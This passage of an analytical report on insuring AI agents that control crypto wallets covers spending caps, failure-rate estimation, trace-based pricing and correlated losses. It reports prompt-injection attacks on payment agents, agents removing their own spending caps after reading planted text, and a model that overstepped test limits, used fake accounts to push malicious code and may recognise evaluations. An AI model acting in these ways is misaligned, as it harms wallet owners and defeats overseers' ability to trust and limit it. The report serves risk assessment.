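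| $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

Operators have published little about how quickly they notice a bad payment. Cyber underwriters already ask whether a company can detect and respond to abnormal behaviour by its agents, according to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. A thief can make detection harder by taking small amounts. Taking $80 an hour comes to $1,920 a day, which stays under the $2,000 cap and may look like ordinary spending. When Cobo's engine blocks a payment, it also shows the agent how much it can still spend and when more will become available. This helps an agent plan its purchases, but a manipulated agent could use it to spend the maximum.

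Losses can exceed $4,000 even if the freeze happens on time when the cap uses fixed periods. Base's permissions restore the full allowance at the start of each period. A thief who strikes just before a reset can take $2,000 at the end of one day, $2,000 during the next and $2,000 at the start of the third, for a total of $6,000 within 48 hours. Cobo and MetaMask prevent this by counting spending over the period leading up to each transaction.

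The owner can rely less on detection by adding a limit over a longer period. Circle's documentation gives an example of caps at $100 per transfer, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. If nobody notices a theft for 30 days, the monthly cap limits the loss to $5,000, while the daily cap alone would have allowed $15,000. An expiry date is even simpler. Ending a $2,000-a-day permission after a week limits the loss to $14,000, even if nobody monitors it. These controls are the most useful ways for an insurer to satisfy the second step of the argument, because it can check the settings instead of relying on the owner's promise to be vigilant.

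### Debts larger than the wallet

A cap limits what leaves the wallet, but the owner may also owe money to other people. An agent could pay a $2,000 deposit on a $50,000 contract for computing power, and the supplier might sue for the remaining $48,000. An agent that manages a client's affairs could miss a payment and cause a loss many times its own balance. The law on these cases is unsettled. David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons told TechRound that there was no clear answer on how to divide liability when an agent makes a purchase above a spending threshold.

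An insurer can deal with this by covering only the assets in the wallet and leaving liability to a separate policy. The bounded-loss argument then holds for the wallet policy, but it is almost no help in pricing the liability policy, where the maximum loss is whatever a court might award.

### What a tight cap costs

A $2,000 daily cap barely restricts most of today's agents. Eco's *Coinbase Agentic Wallets* puts the average x402 payment at about 30 cents as of April 2026. At that size, an agent could make more than 6,000 payments a day before reaching the cap.

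Caps make agents much less useful for paying company invoices or trading. A $15,000 invoice, for example, would need a person's approval. MetaMask restricts trading further by counting each swap as outflow, even though the money never leaves the owner's control. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin, the system counts $20 of outflow. Under a $2,000 cap, the agent can make this pair of swaps with only $1,000 a day.

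The owner can use the insurance premium to decide how tight the cap should be. Raising the cap from $2,000 to $10,000 a day increases the maximum loss in the two-day example from $4,000 to $20,000. At 0.05 incidents a year and the same 60% loading, the premium rises from $320 to $1,600. The higher cap is worthwhile if it earns or saves the owner more than $1,280 a year, after allowing for any loss the policy doesn't cover. An agent that buys data for 30 cents a purchase doesn't need the higher cap, but a company that pays hundreds of invoices a month could easily save that much in staff time.

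## Estimating how often an agent will fail

The $320 premium for a capped wallet assumed 0.05 incidents a year. If an insurer could show that an agent's true rate was 0.005, it could charge a tenth as much. It can look for evidence in past insurance claims, tests of the agent before it gets any money, and records of what the agent has done since.

Insurance claims would be the best evidence, because they record the losses that policies cover, in dollars. But no closed claim histories exist yet for AI agents, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Public incident reports are a poor substitute, because they leave out the agents that worked. Trout and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents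 per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the incident index combines many kinds of harm. The decline is encouraging, but an insurer can't use it to calculate a failure rate for agents that hold assets.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has made 3,000 transfers without a mistake. If each transfer independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1% per transfer. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate that makes 1,000 transfers a month would fail once a month on average.

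After any period without a failure, the insurer still can't rule out an average of three failures per period of that length, however many transfers the agent made. If the busiest agent wallet on Base made its 13.2 million payments in 52 days without an error, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 4.4 million payments, which at that pace still allows 21 failures a year. To lower the bound to 0.05 failures a year, the insurer would need 60 years without a failure from one wallet, or one year without a failure from each of 60 wallets that fail independently.

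An underwriter who already has a rough idea of the rate learns just as slowly. Suppose half of all applicants average 0.002 incidents a year and the other half average 0.05. Three months without an incident raise the chance that an applicant belongs to the safer half from 50% to 50.3%. Ten years without one would raise it to about 62%.

Near misses are more informative. If a policy engine outside the model blocked 12 of an agent's 3,000 attempted transfers, the owner lost nothing, but the insurer can estimate that the agent attempts a forbidden transfer about 0.4% of the time, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.7%. It could then compare two agents even if neither has caused a loss. But a log of blocked transfers would miss wrong payments that the rules allow, so the same agent would look safer under loose rules than under strict ones.

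### Updates, new tasks and attackers

Even the 0.1% bound applies only if future transfers resemble past ones, and a software update can change that overnight. Trout and colleagues point out that employees can be tricked too, but no update alters how all of them think at once. If an operator moves its agent to a new model after 3,000 clean transfers, the insurer has some evidence about the new version, but less than 3,000 transfers on that version would provide. It might count each old transfer as a tenth of a new one. After 300 clean transfers on the new model, it would have the equivalent of 600, and the upper bound would be 0.5%, or five failures a month.

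The choice of a tenth is a guess. Xu and colleagues argue that a major model upgrade should trigger fresh underwriting or a new premium, but they did not measure how much upgrades change failure rates. A new model is usually better on average, but it may still be worse at one operator's job. Changes to the software around the model also matter. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a tool's name crashed its session, a failure that had little to do with the model's ability.

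An agent's record is similarly a less reliable guide when its tasks change. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents with prompt injections meant to benefit the attacker financially. Attacks on airline support succeeded about 56% of the time, several times the rate for some other kinds of customer service in the same test. An agent that has bought data safely for a year may therefore be a poor risk when its owner asks it to pay invoices.

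Attackers are the biggest problem for this calculation because they choose when to strike. Perhaps nobody tried to corrupt any of the 3,000 clean transfers. Unlike fires, thieves seek out weak targets. Once a method works against one agent, they can repeat it against others, and they have more reason to try as the wallet's balance grows. The bound therefore describes the agent's ordinary mistakes at best, and an insurer has to estimate thefts some other way.

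### Pricing from what the agent did

Besides a count of failures, records contain a trace, which is the ordered log of an agent's actions, such as reading files, sending messages and making payments. Xu and colleagues propose "trace-economic underwriting", which uses the trace to estimate how risky a piece of work was and then converts that risk into dollars.

Their unit of insurance is the customer-task-trace episode, which consists of one customer, one kind of task, and the actions the agent took to do it. For each episode, the insurer records the value of the task, the value of the assets exposed, the cost of a check before the agent acts, and the expected claim. The insurer can't set a price from the model alone, because the same database command might be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank.

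A program, with no AI judge involved, sorts each action into a class and scores it on five dimensions:

- irreversibility (*α*), from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a committed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion;
- blast radius (*β*), meaning how many files, records or outside parties the action affects;
- uncertainty (*γ*), for example whether the agent would choose the same action if it ran again;
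- timing (*δ*), meaning whether somebody could still catch an error before it becomes final;
- attribution (*ε*), meaning how well the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score for an action is

*r* = *α* × (*w*₁σ(*β*) + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*δ* + *w*₄*ε*),

where the *w*s are weights that depend on the type of work and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that the owner can fully undo scores zero. The risk of the whole trace, *R*, is 60% of the average score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions, so one dangerous step counts for more than it would in a simple average, although hundreds of safe steps can still dilute it. A final formula turns *R* into a probability of failure, *p* = σ(6*R* − 3) by default, and the insurer is supposed to refit its two constants for each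 type of work.

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes a live database. Most of its ten actions only read files. The database change scores 0.621, which brings *R* to 0.290 and *p* to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

### From a probability to a premium

The expected claim is smaller than the expected loss, because of the policy's terms. Xu and colleagues calculate it as

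*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)].

*S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. E is the average over possible loss sizes. The customer also bears a share *ρ* of what remains, and *v* is a discount for losses that could not be traced to the agent from the logs.

Suppose an agent could lose $40,000, and its policy has a $5,000 deductible and a limit high enough to cover the rest. A loss would produce a $35,000 claim. If the logs are perfect (*v* = 1) and the customer bears no further share of the loss (*ρ* = 0), the expected claim is $350 when the chance of loss is 1% and $1,750 when it is 5%. If *v* is only 0.6 and the customer bears a further 20%, the expected claim at a 1% chance of loss falls from $350 to $168. A customer with poor logs pays less but also gets less, because the insurer expects to reject some of its claims.

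The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*).

Here *θ* is an ordinary percentage loading. CVaR₉₅ (conditional value at risk) is the average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes, and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for it. In the database example, *θ* is 0.05, *λ* is 0.3 and the administration fee is $50, so the premium for one job is $12,324, or 42% of the money at stake.

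The same settings give high premiums for the $40,000 loss. At a 1% chance of loss, a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes involve a $35,000 claim, so those outcomes average $7,000 and the premium is about $2,520, seven times the expected claim. At a 5% chance, the premium is about $12,390. The premiums are this high because the formula prices each episode as if the insurer covered no others. In a pool of 1,000 such episodes that failed independently, the worst 5% of outcomes would average about 17 claims, or $595 per episode, and the premium at a 1% chance of loss would drop to roughly $600. In this example, whether agents fail independently affects the price almost as much as whether the chance of loss is 1% or 5%.

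An insurer can also use the trace to prevent a loss. Under the paper's rule, it should pause the agent for human review when the review would reduce expected claims by more than it costs. The paper puts the cost of a review in financial operations at $220. If reviewers catch 60% of bad actions, reviewing the $40,000 risk saves $210 in expected claims at a 1% chance of loss, slightly less than the review costs, and $1,050 at a 5% chance. The rule would almost never require a person to review a 30-cent payment.

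### How well the method worked

On a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes, charging every customer of a product the same premium produced an average pricing error of $17,700. Trace pricing cut that error to $569. Under the flat premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial users underpaid by up to $55,000. The overcharged customers would leave, which is the adverse selection problem again.

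The $569 figure is much less impressive than it looks, because the pricing method was in effect given a close approximation of the agent's true chance of failure. Xu and colleagues created each synthetic episode by drawing that chance first and then generating four of the five risk dimensions from it, with a little random noise. The experiment shows that an insurer with good information should use it and that flat prices can be badly unfair, but it can't show that traces from real agents contain such good information.

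Real traces suggest that an agent's logs contain some information about whether it will fail. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, Xu and colleagues' risk score predicted failure with an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can check how it was calculated, which is reasonable, since the neural network is only slightly better. But neither is accurate enough for an insurer to rely on it much when setting a single agent's premium. "Failure" here also meant that the agent did not complete its coding task, and most such failures don't cause an insurable loss.

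On 1,000 of the coding traces, adding checks cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,070, while interrupting 18.8% of episodes. A simple rule that stopped every use of a dangerous type of tool interrupted 25.7% and left that average at about $5,020. The dollar losses and the share of each loss that a check prevents both came from the paper's own rules, and nobody observed a reviewer stopping a real loss. The comparison between the two ways of choosing when to interrupt is therefore more believable than the 72%.

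Experts reviewed 300 traces and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The labels were already filled in when the reviewers started, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewers marked the reasoning behind the loss as fully right in only 53.7% of cases and partly right in the rest. The review supports the labels as sensible descriptions of risk, but it doesn't confirm that a loss estimated at $20,000 would have been that amount.

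The larger difficulty is that coding differs from managing a wallet. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so irreversibility separates dangerous coding actions from safe ones very well. It can't do the same for completed blockchain payments, which are all irreversible. A correct payment and a mistaken one can leave traces that differ only in the address. Only 41 of the 1,000 real traces fell under the financial customer profile, and the software sometimes classed a coding trace as financial because of its wording.

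The default formula also gives a 4.7% chance of failure to a trace in which the agent only read. On that basis, an agent making 1,000 payments a month would be expected to fail at least 47 times a month, so an insurer would have to refit the formula with payment data it doesn't have. The relationship between activity and failure may even reverse. In a small check on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that inactive agents could be the ones failing, because rules prevented them from acting.

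More accurate prices did not make the simulated insurer safe either. With *λ* at 0.3, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios, before counting outside capital or reinsurance. Raising *λ* to 1 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The paper also recommends excluding harm from prompt injection unless the customer has followed specified controls. That exclusion would leave out many of the losses that wallet owners worry about most.

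### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before trace pricing reliably beats a flat price. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the number grows in proportion to

*B*⁴*R*⁴*d* / Δ²,

where *B* is the largest possible claim, *R* is now a bound on the size of the recorded features, *d* is the number of features and Δ measures how much better the insurer could predict claims if it knew the customer and the trace. Twice as many relevant features require about twice as many episodes. If the traces are half as informative, the insurer needs four times as many.

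In practice, an insurer can price an agent only if it has a defined role. An agent that buys weather data from three suppliers has few tools and few possible actions, so *d* is limited and last month's episodes are comparable with this month's. An owner who gives an agent $50,000 and tells it to make money sets no such limit. The insurer could still summarise that agent's behaviour in a few numbers, but it could not show the customer, or a court, which activities the premium covered.

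The theorem covers only one way of pricing, so it doesn't prove that general-purpose agents are impossible to insure. It also assumes that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging source, and both updates and attackers violate that assumption. An insurer could still cover a general-purpose agent with a tight spending cap by assuming a high incident rate, as in the previous section, but it would have no good way to give a careful owner a discount.

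### The case for pricing from tests

An insurer can run many copies of an agent through 720,000 simulated payments, equivalent to 60 years at 1,000 a month, instead of waiting 60 years for a clean record. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores in this way until claims data improve. Their premium formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the system's design, its sector and accumulation risk, and divides the result by one minus the profit margin. Performance tests under normal conditions would supply the probability. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system, would indicate how severe a failure could be. Usage data from the model's provider would measure exposure.

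They give two reasons why tests might be better than claims data, besides being available now. Tests apply to a particular system, while industry averages would hide the difference between two agents that use the same model with different safeguards. Tests also measure current agents. They estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a table built from three years of claims would mostly describe agents that nobody uses any more. For the same reason, they recommend repeating the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter.

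Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for agents, so it would gain if customers and other insurers accepted test scores as a basis for pricing. The argument is still sound for ranking applicants. An agent that pays the wrong supplier in 4% of simulated invoices is almost certainly a worse risk than one that does so in 0.1%.

Testing is less useful for setting the premium itself, because someone has to convert the test score into a claim rate. For ordinary errors, the conversion depends on how closely the simulated invoices resemble real ones. For attacks, a test can measure how often an attempt succeeds but not how often anyone will try. If 6% of attempts succeed, one attempt every ten years gives 0.006 thefts a year, and ten attempts a year give 0.6. The insurer can narrow this hundredfold range only by observing how often attackers target real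 wallets.

Trout and colleagues say that general benchmarks are better for spotting trends than for pricing a particular system. They would also reward designs whose safety does not depend on the model resisting a trick. One such design, CaMeL, separates the owner's instructions from the outside text the agent reads, so planted text can't take control of what the agent does. An insurer could give a discount for that design without estimating how easily the model is tricked.

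### How models perform under attack

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurements in *FinVault*, a test of agents doing financial work. They built 31 simulated workplaces, including lending, insurance and payments, with databases that the agents could change. They derived 107 weaknesses from real regulatory cases and tried eight methods of attack on each, for 856 attacks per model. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a forbidden change or consequence in the simulated system, not if the agent merely said something it shouldn't have. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

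| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Payment attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one method exploited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

The differences between models are large enough to matter to an insurer. On payments, Qwen3-Max failed more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall average can be misleading, because Gemini-Flash-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same average but Gemini failed almost twice as often on payments. Some differences are also too small to rely on. The two Claude models failed on payments seven and ten times in 112 attempts, a gap that could easily be chance.

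The last column is closer to what a determined thief could achieve. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted over 93% of individual attacks, but an attacker who tried all eight methods would have exploited about a quarter of the weaknesses. To an insurer comparing the two Claude models, Haiku would look slightly safer by the average, but Sonnet would look safer by the last column.

Insurers can't use these rates to estimate how often a current agent would lose money. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. Only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injections. Many of the others used role play or invented scenarios to persuade the agent, which is harder to do to a payment agent that talks only to its owner.

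Newer results suggest lower failure rates for the best models, but not zero. In *I-HITL* (2026), planted text got agents running on seven of the ten models tested to remove their own spending cap at least once. It never worked on the Claude models, and the more advanced GPT and Gemini models were generally more resistant. As with any test that finds no failures, the strength of the Claude result depends on how many times the testers tried. After learning of the study's results, Circle added a warning to its documentation not to give agents access to email.

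Evidence about ordinary reliability is thinner. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR did not report how often this happened. An instruction such as "pay the supplier once the second delivery arrives" is easier than those tasks, so a payment agent should misread it less often. An insurer still needs to know whether that means once in 1,000 payments or once in a million.

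### Rare, deliberate misbehaviour

An agent can also break a rule that its logs show it took into account, and tests sometimes reveal this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

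With only 43 runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be anything from 10% to 36%. Those figures don't apply to a payment agent, because the task was hacking and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The result shows that testers can find misbehaviour when it is common under the conditions they create.

Testers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Nobody would pay for that many runs to insure a single wallet with a maximum loss of $4,000, but insurers could spread the cost across every wallet that uses the same model. If the behaviour depends on something the test lacks, such as a balance above $1 million or a sign that nobody is watching, more runs won't reveal it.

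The agent may also behave well because it recognises the test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the AISI exercise, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks that companies report. If test scores determined premiums, operators would also be tempted to tune their agents to the tests.

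In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Limited abilities offer little reassurance to an insurer of wallets, because an agent that already holds the key to a wallet needs no special skill to empty it.

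Records of real behaviour avoid the problem of artificial tests, but someone has to find the bad events in them. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. As it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity.

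The estimated rate is one incident in 47,000 transcripts from the first search and one in 120 million from the second. Most of the difference comes from which transcripts Anthropic counted. The first search covered tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, while the second deliberately included a huge amount of unrelated work. An insurer with a wallet's logs would also have to choose what to count. The useful denominator is the number of times the agent had both the chance and some reason to send the money elsewhere. Including millions of automatic payments to one address would make the agent look misleadingly safe.

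## Losses that strike many agents at once

Even if an insurer knew how often each agent fails, it would still have to find out whether agents fail together. Suppose it covers 10,000 wallets, each with a 1% chance per year of an incident that loses $4,000, the most its spending cap allows. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $400,000. If the wallets fail independently, the standard deviation is about ten claims, or $40,000. With a 60% loading, premiums come to $640,000, enough to pay 160 claims, and that many independent failures in one year is next to impossible.

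Pooling works here because a loss from one wallet doesn't make a loss from another more likely. With four times as many wallets, expected claims quadruple but the standard deviation only doubles, so the insurer can charge each owner less for uncertainty.

If one fault makes half the agents send away as much as their caps allow, the insurer owes $4,000 for each of 5,000 agents, or $20 million. The claims all arrive in the same week and equal 50 years of ordinary claims.

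### Why more policies do not help

Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. In most years claims arise independently, but with probability *q* a shared fault occurs. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim per policy approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²,

where *S* is the average claim per policy in a year with the shared fault and *I* is the average in an ordinary year. The number of policies does not appear. Adding wallets averages out the bad luck of individual owners, but each new wallet is as exposed to the shared fault as the ones the insurer already covers.

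If the shared fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, *S* is $2,000 and *I* is $40. The table compares the standard deviation of the average claim with and without the shared fault.

| Wallets insured | Independent failures only | With the shared fault |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $40 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $4 | $195 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $195 |

Raising the premium by half would cover the increase in the expected claim, from $40 to about $60 per wallet, but the insurer would also need $20 million ready. According to Trout and colleagues, solvency rules typically require enough capital for a loss that happens once in 200 years. This loss is more frequent, at once in 100 years, so the insurer would typically have to hold capital for it. If investors want 5% a year for putting $20 million at risk, that capital costs $1 million a year, or $100 per wallet, which is more than the expected claim.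 A large insurer would need less, because the same capital also supports its unrelated fire and motor policies.

The 1% figure is invented, and an insurer would struggle to estimate the real one. A year of data on 10,000 wallets provides 10,000 observations of whether a wallet failed on its own, but only one of whether a shared fault occurred.

### What agents have in common

The most obvious shared cause is a flaw in a model that many agents use. Trout and colleagues point out that such a flaw could quickly affect every application built on the model, although researchers have so far found and patched the known examples. They add that the risk is lower because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is much less useful when the model keeps running and pays a thief than when it stops responding,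 because nothing prompts the developer to switch.

An update can give every agent that receives it the same flaw. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the model had become sycophantic, and reversed the change a week later. A payment agent with the same tendency might give in to more requests from strangers. If owners took a week to notice, each wallet with a $2,000 daily cap could lose $14,000, and 5,000 wallets could lose $70 million. Ordinary software has already failed this way, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024. A study cited by Trout and colleagues estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

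Attackers can also reuse a method. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that spread by making each agent pass the planted text to others. Shared standards for connecting agents to their tools offer another route. Of the 30 prominent agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 support the Model Context Protocol. Trout and colleagues say that no such universal attack has yet caused a major loss, and that developers' frequent patches limit how long a weakness lasts. On a blockchain, though, a patch protects only the agents the attack has not reached.

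A fault at a wallet provider could be worse than any of these, because the provider may also enforce the cap. If each wallet holds $100,000 and the fault disables the cap on half the wallets, the loss is $500 million instead of $20 million. Putting the cap in a smart contract means it no longer depends on the provider's servers, but thousands of accounts may then rely on the same contract code.

Agents can also cause a shared loss by reacting to one another, even if every agent works as designed. Suppose a trading pool of the kind described earlier holds 1 million tokens and $1 million. Ten agents each hold 50,000 tokens and are programmed to sell them all if the price falls by 9%. One agent sells for an unrelated reason, which lowers the price by 9.3%. The other nine then sell, and the price ends 56% below where it started. The ten agents together receive about $333,000 for tokens that were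 worth $500,000 at the starting price.

Trout and colleagues compare such feedback to the flash crashes caused by trading algorithms. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures among multiple agents. A wallet insurer can avoid most of the risk from such feedback by excluding trading losses, as custody insurers exclude losses from falling prices.

### Checking the 80% figure

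How much a model flaw would cost depends on how many of the insured wallets use that model. Trout and colleagues write that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, but the figure they cite measures spending. It comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the annual report on business AI from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Using a survey of 495 decision-makers at American companies, they estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three at 77%, so the total can change a lot within a year.

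Most of the spending was not on agents. Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of large companies' deployments, and 27% of startups', as true agents. They also note that independent developers, who run many of the agents that have wallets, increasingly use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

Staufer and colleagues provide better evidence about agents. Almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on models from the same three companies, though nine let the user choose among providers. But they left out agents built for one narrow job, such as a program that only buys weather data. "Over 80%" therefore fairly describes what American businesses spent in late 2025, but it is only a rough guide to the wallets an insurer would cover. For a single fault, the largest company's share matters more than the three companies' combined share. A flaw in every Anthropic model would have affected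 about 40% of that spending, not far from the half in the example.

Spreading wallets across models reduces the risk if the models fail independently. With three equally popular models, each with its own 1% chance of a fault that hits half the wallets that use it, the standard deviation falls from $195 to about $113 per wallet. With ten models, it falls to $62.

Different models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. The more accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and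 Gemini on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them, so the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline. This is a good objection to the claim that AI companies are copying one another, but it does not help an insurer much, because a fake invoice that fools every model will produce many claims at once whatever the reason. Losses from deliberate attacks may be less correlated than losses from the models' own mistakes. Some models in the FinVault tests resisted attacks far better than others, so an attack that works on one may well fail on another.

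### Whether custody is any different

Custodians share suppliers too. The thieves who robbed Bybit through its wallet supplier, Safe, could have attacked Safe's other customers, though someone might then have noticed sooner.

Custody is far more concentrated in dollar terms than agent payments are. Coinbase alone holds the keys to hundreds of billions of dollars. But an insurer can inspect a company of that size and cap the coverage it offers. The concentration of risk among agents is harder to inspect and limit because it is spread over thousands of small policies, whose owners may not know which version of a model they are running.

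Agents can share signing software, as custodians do, but they can also share the model that decides what to sign. A theft that exploits a flaw in shared custody software usually has to get past each firm's own staff before money leaves cold storage, which takes time. A flaw in a shared model can move money from thousands of wallets before anyone notices. A single fault could therefore probably affect a larger share of an insurer's agent policies than of its custody policies, while costing much less per policy.

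### Who is left with the $20 million

Wallet providers and insurers can limit the loss. If the wallet provider froze every agent within 24 hours of the first bad transfers, each affected wallet would lose $2,000 over one day instead of $4,000 over two, and the total would be $10 million. Trout and colleagues suggest building such circuit breakers for whole populations of agents, like trading halts on a stock exchange. An insurer could also require owners to install updates in stages, or refuse to cover more than 1,000 wallets that use the same model.

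For whatever loss remains, the table shows how six arrangements would divide the $20 million. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Insurer | Wallet owners | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aggregate limit of $5 million per event | $5 million | $15 million | – |
| Exclusion of model providers' failures | – | $20 million | – |
| Reinsurance above $2 million | $2 million | – | Reinsurers: $18 million |
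| Catastrophe bond above $2 million | $2 million | – | Investors: $18 million |
| Mutual owned by the wallet owners | – | $20 million, shared by all members | – |
| Government backstop above $10 million | $10 million | – | Taxpayers: $10 million |

An aggregate limit is the most an insurer will pay for many claims combined. Here, each owner who lost $4,000 would receive $1,000. The policy has to define when several losses count as one event. If two thieves use the same published prompt injection a week apart, the insurer owes up to $5 million if the thefts count as one event and up to $10 million if they count as two.

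Excluding failures of the model provider protects the insurer completely, and Trout and colleagues recommend it for now. But the exclusion leaves owners with a loss they could have done little to prevent. They could try to recover the money from the provider, but Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim such damages in their contracts. A broad exclusion could also remove most of the cover, because nearly every mistake an agent makes starts with its model's output. To apply a narrow one, a claims adjuster may have to run the same prompts through the model without the owner's software and compare the results. That would cost too much for a single $4,000 claim, although one investigation might settle 5,000 claims with the same cause.

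Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. If the shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the reinsurer's expected loss is $180,000 a year. If it charged 3% of its $18 million limit, the premium would be $540,000, or $54 per wallet, more than the $40 needed for ordinary claims. Reinsurers can absorb the loss because they also cover unrelated risks such as hurricanes. But a reinsurer that sold the same cover to ten insurers whose customers all use the same model would owe $180 million if the fault occurred.

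A catastrophe bond passes the risk to investors, who receive high interest and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The issuer holds the full amount in a trust, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay. Trout and colleagues say that such bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also need someone to assess the risk, and the cost would be hard to justify for $18 million.

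A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual of wallet owners would not solve the problem, because its members are exposed to the same fault. Dividing the $20 million among all 10,000 members would cost each $2,000, fifty times what ordinary claims cost them in a year. Trout and colleagues instead propose a mutual of AI developers for catastrophic losses, modelled on the one that American nuclear operators own. The developers' shareholders would then bear the loss, and each company would have a reason to check the others' safety. But the mutual would have only a few large members, so companies that had done nothing wrong would still pay for much of the loss.

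### Harm outside the wallets

As long as the caps work, 10,000 wallets that each suffer one incident can lose at most $40 million in total. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but consider losses above about $50 billion largely beyond them. A $50 billion loss would require 12.5 million wallets to lose $4,000 each. A government backstop for capped wallets would therefore subsidize losses that private insurers can handle.

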